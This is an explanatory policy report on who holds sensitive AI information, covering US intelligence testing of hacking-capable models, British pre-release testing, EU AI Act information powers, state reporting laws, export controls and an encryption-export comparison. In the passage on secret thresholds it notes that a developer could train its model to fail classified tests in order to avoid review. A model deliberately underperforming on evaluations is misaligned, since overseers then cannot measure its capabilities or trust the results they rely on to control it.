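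On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after the administration's preferred term for AI. As director, Clayton coordinates the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The group's other leading members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

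*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by October 15. The task force has 120 days to write a report for the president, due in February 2027. One question in the charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has already told laboratories to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

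The task force coordinates policy, and no published document gives it custody of test results or incident reports. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was still unclear what authority the role carried and whether it included reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). Separately, a presidential memorandum of June 5 told the intelligence director, the NSA and the secretaries of defence and energy to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. To do this well, they need information about how companies protect them now.

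An intelligence office has advantages as a coordinator. Its staff already have clearances and work on classified networks, unlike most Commerce Department staff. They may also know what foreign services are looking for. If a developer reports unusual traffic on its network, intelligence analysts might recognise the method from an attack elsewhere and warn other developers, which a civilian testing centre could seldom do alone.

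But intelligence agencies also have their own uses for the material. The NSA protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, so it might want to use a model that finds software flaws as well as contain it. It may be slow to publish a finding that would prompt foreign targets to repair their systems. Companies may also hesitate to report an embarrassing incident to an office that also conducts espionage, particularly if they have customers abroad. Governments also tend to treat one another's intelligence files as legitimate targets for spying, as the American reaction to the OPM breach suggested.

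### Should the threshold be secret?

A published threshold would reveal to an adversary which level of hacking ability worries the NSA. Published results would show which company had reached it, and so whose weights were most worth stealing. If the test tasks leaked, a foreign laboratory could use them to measure its own progress, and an American developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail them.

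This reasoning has different force for each kind of material that the government now withholds.

| Material | Present status | Value to an adversary if published | Value to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and methods | Classified | High: a yardstick, and tasks to train on | Checking whether the tests measure real hacking ability |
| Threshold | Classified | Moderate: the level that concerns the NSA | Checking whether similar models get similar treatment |
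| Results for unreleased models | Shared "as appropriate" | High: a guide to what to steal | Preparing defences before release |
| Results for released models | Shared "as appropriate" | Low, unless they reveal a working bypass | Judging risks and choosing models |
| The framework | Unclassified, unpublished | Low, without details of particular systems | Seeing who reviews models and how they handle data |

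The general subject of the threshold is public because the order names "advanced cyber capabilities". Companies also announce which of their models are best at hacking. For instance, OpenAI released Astra as the first model to reach the highest cybersecurity risk level on the company's own scale, according to Axios. An adversary could therefore conclude that Astra would be worth stealing without seeing the NSA's results.

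Even the exact threshold may be hard to hide for long. For example, four models might score 52, 61, 70 and 78 on a public hacking test, with the two strongest going to selected partners first and the other two going straight to the public. If the public test roughly tracks the classified one, an outsider could guess that the threshold lies between 61 and 70. A later model that scored 66 and went straight to the public would narrow the range to 66–70. The guess could be wrong, because companies also stagger releases for commercial reasons and may decline to take part. But each release would add evidence, and a foreign intelligence service could collect it as easily as anyone else.

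Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. A developer has a reason to complain if the NSA wrongly designates its harmless model, provided the developer learns enough about the result. But if the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer benefits, and nobody else has seen the test.

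Such a mistake could easily arise from the way testers run a benchmark. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice system on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An outside researcher who could read the method would probably notice the problem at once, but if the method is classified, someone with access to it has to catch the error.

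The federation proposes keeping the benchmark classified and having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This is the most practical answer to the problem of errors, but the centres depend on government agencies for their work, including the ones whose judgement they would be checking. Each centre that received the material would also be another place from which someone could steal it. Using only one or two centres would limit that risk.

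However, outside assessors with clearances could not warn the public. A hospital that is not a trusted partner may have no notice that a model able to break into its software is about to be released. The clearinghouse could help by distributing patches without revealing which model found the flaws, but only for flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. A short public notice that a new model had become much better at finding a certain kind of flaw would let other organisations prepare. Attackers would also learn from it where to look, so the government would sometimes have good reason to wait until patches were available.

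The case for withholding results is weaker for Chinese models. Moonshot can test Kimi K3 itself, and others can test the published version. Publishing an American assessment would mostly reveal to China how well American testers work, and CAISI could leave out its methods. Budd's point about warning businesses is therefore strongest for these models. The July assessment of Kimi K3 shows that officials could publish such findings when they chose to.

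Secret rules also give officials room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls on Anthropic left the framework voluntary "in name only". It notes that in July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The centre, a liberal think tank, imagines officials naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. That example is speculative, but nobody outside the process can now check the choice of partners against a standard. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure. These criteria would reveal little to an adversary, unlike a complete list of partners, which would show where else to look for an unreleased model.

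## Allied and state governments as holders of the information

American developers also give information to allied and state governments. British officials test their models by agreement, the European Union can demand documents by law, and California receives regular reports. These governments are friendly, but their files would be useful to a hostile one. Whether US export law treats a recipient as foreign is a poor guide to how well the recipient can protect those files. The law treats a British official as a foreign national, just as it does a Chinese one, although it requires a licence much less often for transfers to Britain. A Californian official is usually not a foreign national, but works for a state that has no intelligence service of its own.

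### The dispute over British testing

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the leading developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, though comparable American organisations did get access. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

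Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He added that the institute still saw some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the letter also said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, which would mean Anthropic had not singled out Britain.

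On September 24 Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes the official giving another reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

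Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's story. If the request covered those models, the institute could by then use the public versions like any customer, but it would still have lacked the early or less guarded versions that testers learn most from.

The request set the sequence of testing but did not ban British tests. In practice, the sequence can determine whether a British test happens at all. If a company finishes a model 30 days before its planned launch and US agencies take 20 days to test it, the institute has ten days left. If the agencies take the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, the institute has no time to test unless the company postpones the launch.

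The official's security argument has some force for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because American agencies would want to repair their systems before more people could use it. Every extra tester also has accounts that an intruder could take over. But the United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, so it is hard to see why a British testing team should be a much greater risk than the private companies that had early access to Mythos. The developer's nationality does not affect how well the institute protects a model, so an argument based on nationality is about who should have control.

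Putting Britain last would also have weakened a check on the NSA's classified testing. The Federation of American Scientists had objected that no qualified outsider could catch mistakes in that testing. A British team with its own methods could catch some, provided it saw the model before the public did.

The British government responded mildly. In a statement carried by Business Standard, it said the institute still worked closely with the US government and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared American laboratories were turning protectionist.

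The Trump administration soon backed down. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. On December 2 the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented results from pre-release testing, which included a later Mythos model.

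Neither government appears to have published the terms. Asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In July, after the export order against Anthropic, Oxford researchers had given Parliament a similar warning, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. A voluntary arrangement gives the institute no legal right to the next model. It does have one security advantage, which is that a developer can legally withhold anything it doubts the institute can protect.

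### What developers must give Brussels

The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. Other information reaches the Commission in three ways:

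- **Technical documentation.** The developer must keep a file on the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. The file must explain the main design choices and the reasons for them. For models with systemic risk it also covers test results and red-teaming. The developer hands it over when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks.
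- **Model reports.** Companies that signed the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice send the AI Office a report by the time they release a model with systemic risk. It explains why they consider the risk acceptable and describes their safety and security measures. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
- **Incident reports.** The act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

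*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed the code must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

The quarterly notices that BIS proposed covered future training runs, while most of the material in these European files concerns a model that is already on the market or about to reach it. But the technical documentation would give a thief more know-how than the notices, because it explains the reasons behind a successful design, and a rival laboratory could learn a good deal from those. The test samples could also be dangerous if one contained a detailed answer about a biological weapon.

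### Powers in force since August 2026

The duties on developers of new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation described above and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Office may ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

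A company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million. The maximum fine for refusing to answer BIS's survey was $10,000.

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Mätzler dates the first requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives August 29. In one set, the Commission asked about model security, including protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, as well as independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of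 their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the security questions, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they were leading developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

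A legal right to examine a model has not guaranteed access. In May 2026, before these powers applied, the Commission was relying on offers from companies. OpenAI offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos went more slowly. The EU needed American approval for Mythos, and Washington at first opposed giving it to other governments in order to keep its technological lead, according to people cited in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. The June export order complicated the talks further. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

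In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Article 92 applies to models on the European market, so the Commission may not be able to use it for a model that a company offers only to American organisations.

### Article 78 and the readers of the file

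Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the law to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it.

In these respects the European rule is better than section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which sets no security standard and no deadline for deletion. But "adequate" is a vague standard, and Article 78 does not require the people who read the information to have a security clearance. It also sets no deadline for telling a developer that someone has stolen its information.

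Many people could read this information. Besides the AI Office, national authorities in 27 countries may ask for technical documentation. The Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The experts and the adviser do not automatically receive every file, but the panel can ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its work. The Commission and member states may also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

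Members of the public can request documents from EU institutions. The Commission can refuse if release would harm public security. It can also refuse if release would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A security plan would therefore probably be better protected from disclosure than an ordinary business document.

Theft is harder to rule out. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the stolen material later appeared online. The companies could not sell the vaccine in Europe without giving the agency such files, so their own security could not have prevented this loss. A developer that has to answer the AI Office's requests for information would be in much the same position.

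The Commission has said little publicly about its own security measures. When journalists asked in May how it would secure access to advanced models, a spokesperson said it would take the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the Commission could at least state who has access to the files, whether it keeps them on a separate network and how quickly it would report a breach.

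American objections have mostly concerned cost and control. When Google signed the code in 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, although he was responding to a fine on Google under a different law, as Soares reported. Google's objection is the most relevant to security. It is partly addressed by the rule that authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, but the protection depends on how the AI Office applies that rule, and the office's questions are not public.

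### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 places some duties, including incident reporting, on smaller companies that train such models. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, but chose a different kind of agency and set a shorter deadline.

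| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |
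| Other filings | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, normally every three months | A statement of ownership and contacts |
| Protection from public-records requests | Explicit exemption for incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports | At least the state's general exemptions for trade secrets and for records that could endanger IT security |

Developers must also publish their safety frameworks. In California they may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Many of the most sensitive details therefore stay with the developers.

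The summaries of internal use are probably the most sensitive documents that California receives. A foreign intelligence service might learn from one that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, and would then know whose weights to steal. SB 53 therefore requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect these summaries from unauthorised access and limit them to staff with a specific need to know.

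The office or the state attorney general may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised annual summary, but there are so few large developers that readers may still be able to identify them.

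Under California's law, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company might therefore have no duty to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its weights if nobody was hurt. If the company had signed the European code, it would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even if it did not have to tell the state government.

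### Whether a state office can withstand a foreign intelligence service

Exemptions from public-records law stop journalists and competitors from obtaining a file by request, but they do not protect it from hackers. Between May 2021 and February 2022, the Chinese state-sponsored group APT41 broke into the networks of at least six US state governments, according to the security company Mandiant. One of its ways in was a web application that states use to track diseases in livestock. State networks have many such entry points, and the security of a file on an AI developer depends on how well it is separated from them.

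States also expose data by accident. In 2022 a faulty online dashboard published by California's Department of Justice exposed personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. The attorney general, who heads the department, now enforces SB 53 and can receive reports from developers' employees.

The two receiving offices have relevant experience. California's Office of Emergency Services leads the state's cybersecurity centre, which works with federal agencies. New York's Department of Financial Services has collected reports of cyberattacks from banks and insurers since 2017, also with a 72-hour deadline. Even so, neither office is likely to be able to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service for years, since better-funded federal agencies have failed to. State officials also cannot classify the files under the federal order. A federal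 agency that received a copy might be able to classify it, but the state's copy could remain on a state network.

The best protection for now is that the state files contain little detail. California asks for summaries of risk assessments and does not routinely collect security plans, full test results or training methods. The state would lose this protection if it asked for the kind of detail that the European Union can demand.

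In the earlier example of a central archive, each custodian had a 4% chance of a breach every year. At that rate, if Washington, London, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all held copies of a developer's file alongside the developer itself, the file's annual chance of leaking would rise to 21.7% (1 − 0.96⁶). In reality the six would hold different material, so a breach in Sacramento would do much less damage than one at the developer. Each government that asks for the full file brings the real risk closer to 21.7%.

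### When a regulatory filing is an export

When a developer in San Francisco sends unpublished technical documentation to a regulator in Brussels, the transfer is an export to the extent that the documentation counts as technology under the export regulations, even though the regulator demanded it. Encrypting the file during transmission does not change this, because the regulations exempt some transfers of encrypted data but treat giving a foreign recipient the means to read controlled technology as a release.

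However, most exports need no licence. No control-list entry in force appears to cover training methods for general-purpose models as such. A developer can normally send unlisted technology to Belgium without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is barred. The developer would still need to check passages on listed subjects, such as chip design or certain kinds of encryption. Under current rules, the developer can therefore probably export the filing without seeking permission.

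The same reasoning applies to other ways of sharing:

- **A published framework or training-data summary** falls outside the regulations because anyone can read it.
- **A test through an online interface** is probably not an export of the model, according to BIS's past advice on remote use of software.
- **A report to California** does not leave the country, but it could be a deemed export if it contained controlled technology and a foreign national on the state's staff read it.
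- **A copy of the weights** sent to a tester in London or Brussels would be an export, and any future control on weights would apply to it.

If BIS brought back entry 4E091, the abandoned 2025 control on model weights, the European paperwork would change little, because a model report contains no weights. The control would matter if the AI Office wanted to run a model on its own machines under Article 92. A suitable exception might have been available under the 2025 rule, which favoured 18 allies, including Belgium and Britain. Testing through an interface would avoid the control, unless Congress gave BIS power over remote access.

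A new entry for know-how would be much more disruptive. The technical documentation describes training methods and the reasons for them, which such an entry would be meant to control. Developers might need a licence before answering an Article 91 request, and would have to consider who in Brussels would read the answer. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology abroad to a national of a third country counts as a further export, with exceptions for some employees. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 favoured allies. If BIS used the same list, a German official might be able to read a file that a Polish colleague could not.

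An existing export-license exception for transfers to governments would help Britain more than the EU. It covers NATO agencies and the agencies of cooperating national governments, including Britain's and Belgium's, but does not mention EU institutions. BIS could also exclude newly listed technology from the exception.

Officials could restrict technical information about a particular model without a new entry by sending a letter like the June 2026 order to Anthropic, although a court might question the legal basis. That order made no exception for allied regulators. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the department eased the order, according to the Business Standard article on ENISA.

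A developer could then risk criminal penalties in the United States if it answered the European Commission without a licence, and a fine of up to 3% of its turnover if it refused. The Code of Practice partly addresses this conflict by letting signatories redact a model report where national security law requires it. The same clause could let a company leave out the NSA's classified findings about its model. The AI Act has no matching exception for requests under Article 91.

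Under controls on know-how, a developer might need a licence to send a document describing a training method to the AI Office in confidence. It might not need one to post the same document on its website, where Chinese laboratories could read it, because published information falls outside the regulations. BIS could avoid this inconsistency by exempting filings that an allied regulator requires by law, provided the regulator limits who reads them, keeps them on a separate network and deletes them on a fixed date.

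## Encryption: technical disclosure as a condition of export

American companies have long had to describe many of their encryption products to the US government before selling them abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and banks, phone makers and foreign armies all depend on it. Of all export controls, this requirement most resembles the reporting that governments want from AI developers, because companies hand over technical details of commercial products and an intelligence agency reads them.

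### From munition to commercial product

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). When companies began to sell encryption, the government treated it as a munition. Before 1983, every export needed its own licence from the State Department. Officials later moved some weaker products to the Commerce Department's list, including mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1996 an MIT student found such a key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer.

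The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) concluded that the government had two main purposes in controlling encryption exports. The first was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, because that spread would make foreign messages harder to read. The second was to monitor and influence what companies developed, and licensing let officials "learn in detail" what the products could do.

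On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the State Department's export-control list to the Commerce Department's. A White House memorandum (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. The Commerce Department's rules normally required officials to consider whether foreign companies already sold a comparable product, but *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) exempted encryption from that requirement. Clinton's stated reason was that officials could not discuss the foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Justice Department also gained a vote in the committees that settled disputes over encryption licences.

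The main loosening came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private buyers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. The bureau, which later became BIS, wrote that the review was meant to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". The government had thus largely given up restricting the export of strong encryption, but it still usually required companies to explain first how their products worked.

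### Published source code and the Bernstein case

A lawsuit had meanwhile challenged the licensing of published code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" the academic paper, the source code or a set of instructions in English. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued in 1995.

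A federal district judge ruled in Bernstein's favour, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed. The majority opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999) held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint on speech. Officials could refuse a licence for any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered hardly a limit. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

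The appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The 2000 rule let people post most freely available source code online if they told the bureau where it was or sent a copy. Bernstein argued that this was still too burdensome, but the district court dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on that argument. The case therefore left no appeals court precedent.

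Today, published source code is mostly outside the regulations, like other published information. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires notice only for published code with "non-standard cryptography", which means unpublished or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has approved. The appeals judges' reasoning would threaten a licensing rule for AI research papers more than it would a reporting rule, because a developer that has to send the government a quarterly report can still publish whatever it likes.

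### What companies file today

Under BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, how much a company must disclose depends on the product. The "favoured countries" in the table are mostly European allies, but also include Japan.

| Product | What the company files | When it can export |
|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary products | An entry in a yearly list, with most finished mass-market products exempt | At once |
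| Encryption chips and code libraries; products with non-standard cryptography; certain forensic tools | A classification request with technical details; for some forensic tools, also half-yearly sales reports | At once to favoured countries, after 30 days elsewhere |
| High-capacity network equipment; unpublished source code; tools for breaking into networks | A classification request with technical details; half-yearly sales reports | At once to favoured countries, after 30 days to private buyers elsewhere |

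In a classification request, a company asks BIS to decide which entry on the control list covers its product. For most ordinary products, the company can decide this itself. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) ended the 30-day wait for most mass-market products and introduced the yearly list.

BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742* lists the detailed questions. A company must describe the encryption algorithms and key lengths, how the product generates and manages keys, and which communication protocols it supports. It must name the suppliers of any encryption components, with part numbers and versions, and explain how the product stops users from altering the encryption. If the product uses a proprietary algorithm, the company must supply the algorithm's source code. A company that wants to export source code must also provide the sections that handle encryption and keys if officials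 ask for them.

Under the regulations, an "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, reviews all these requests and reports. The coordinator is the NSA, although the regulations do not name it. The Center for Astrophysics' *Export Compliance FAQ* gives an NSA email address for the coordinator, and a sample form from BIS refers to reports "for submission to BIS and NSA". According to BIS's *Guidelines for Submitting Review Requests for Encryption Items* (2003), companies then had to send the coordinator a separate copy of each request. They now file requests only with BIS but still send yearly and half-yearly reports to both agencies.

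### One product through the procedure

Suppose an Ohio company makes a virtual private network (VPN) gateway, which encrypts traffic between a business's offices. The gateway uses 256-bit keys and can encrypt 1,000 megabits per second. A VPN gateway counts as high-capacity network equipment if its keys are longer than 80 bits and it can encrypt at least 250 megabits per second, so the company must file a classification request.

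1. On March 2 the company submits the request through BIS's online filing system, with its answers to the questionnaire and a data sheet. BIS's *Encryption review (CCATS)* tells applicants to compare the product with each of the regulation's criteria.
2. The same day, the company can start shipping to Germany and Japan.
3. BIS and the NSA review the request. If BIS asks for more information, the company has 14 days to reply and can request up to 14 more. BIS can also put the request on hold, which stops the 30-day clock.
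4. If BIS has not objected or stopped the clock, the company can sell to private businesses in Brazil from April 1. It can also sell to some government bodies there, but "more sensitive" ones, such as the armed forces, require a licence or a special arrangement that lasts four years.
5. By August 1 the company reports its sales from January to June. If it sold 40 gateways directly to a Brazilian retailer, it gives the retailer's name and address and the quantity. It does not have to report sales to Britain, Canada or Australia.

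The company also makes a smaller gateway that encrypts 100 megabits per second. If the gateway meets none of the other criteria for closer review, the company can classify it itself and export it at once. The company then lists it in a report due the following February 1, which can be emailed as a spreadsheet. If an update later raised the speed to 300 megabits per second, the company would have to file a classification request.

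A company that wanted to avoid the questionnaire could stay just under the threshold by selling a gateway that encrypted 240 megabits per second. The National Research Council recognised that clear rules have this drawback, because companies go right up to the limit. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. Officials could instead judge each case, but then companies could not tell in advance what they may do.

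### Who may read the filings

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code) requires the government to withhold these filings from Freedom of Information Act requesters unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The provision covers licence applications, classification requests and the government's replies, as well as information that companies submit under a reporting requirement.

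The provision also covers information the government obtains through "other operations" under the act. This probably includes much of what Anthropic gave the Commerce Department while negotiating an end to the June 2026 order, even if the company never filed a licence application.

Its protection extends to facts that look harmless. Under an earlier export law, the Commerce Department's general counsel refused a request for the names of licence holders. The refusal rested partly on the aggregation argument that the names, "together with other available information", could reveal competitively significant facts, according to the court opinion in *Lessner v. Department of Commerce*, published by Justia.

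Several groups inside government can still obtain the filings:

- **Congress.** The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request them. The committee may not disclose confidential material further unless the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.
- **The Government Accountability Office.** Congress's auditors may see the filings but may disclose confidential material only to Congress.
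- **Agencies that enforce export controls.** They must share relevant information with one another, as far as this is consistent with protecting intelligence and law enforcement sources.
- **Other federal agencies.** They can receive licensing or enforcement information case by case.

The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* had interpreted the earlier law similarly, concluding that the law's confidentiality clause barred disclosure to the public but not to other federal agencies, including intelligence agencies.

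Like the confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act, section 1761(h) sets no security standard for storage and no date for deletion. It also does not require officials to tell a company who has read its filing. BIS's plan to have AI developers email their quarterly notices was consistent with its existing practice. Email is probably adequate for most of the yearly encryption list, because the products are already on sale, but it is less suitable for the half-yearly reports, which name customers.

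The filings are more sensitive when combined. The Ohio company's questionnaire describes how its gateway creates keys, and its sales report identifies a Brazilian retailer that bought 40 of them. Someone with both documents knows a good deal about how that retailer protects its traffic. If the gateway uses IPsec, a common VPN standard, the company must also describe the identifying codes the device can send when it sets up a connection. An eavesdropper could use those codes to recognise the gateway on a network.

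### How far the comparison with AI holds

The encryption rules show that companies can routinely give an intelligence agency technical information about private products and still run a successful export business. The rules limit the burden by requiring at most an entry in a yearly list for a low-risk product, and BIS asks detailed questions only about products that meet published criteria. A similar system for AI might ask most developers for a model's name, size and release date, and require security descriptions only from the few whose models showed dangerous capabilities in testing.

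The encryption procedure is also more predictable than the Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic in 2026. A company knows the questions before it applies and can export if BIS does not respond within 30 days, but Anthropic had neither assurance.

The contents of the filings differ much more. An encryption company usually describes a finished product that it is about to sell. Once it is on sale, a foreign intelligence service can buy the product and take it apart, so obtaining the filing would save the service some work but reveal little that it could not learn otherwise. BIS's proposed AI notices would have covered planned training runs, before there was a model to buy and examine. Some AI models also remain in internal use for months or never go on sale.

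A good encryption product is also designed to stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. The questionnaire does not cover customers' keys, so someone who stole the answers could not use them to decrypt messages protected by a sound product. An AI company's security plan is different, because knowing about a gap in the defences directly helps a thief. The encryption questionnaire also does not require a list of known weaknesses, whereas BIS wanted AI developers to report the flaws their red teams had found.

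The comparison is closest for unpublished source code and proprietary algorithms, which an encryption company may have to hand over even though a buyer could not easily extract them from the product. A flaw in the code could expose every customer. An AI developer's unpublished training methods would be valuable to a rival for longer than most such code, because the rival could use them for its own future models.

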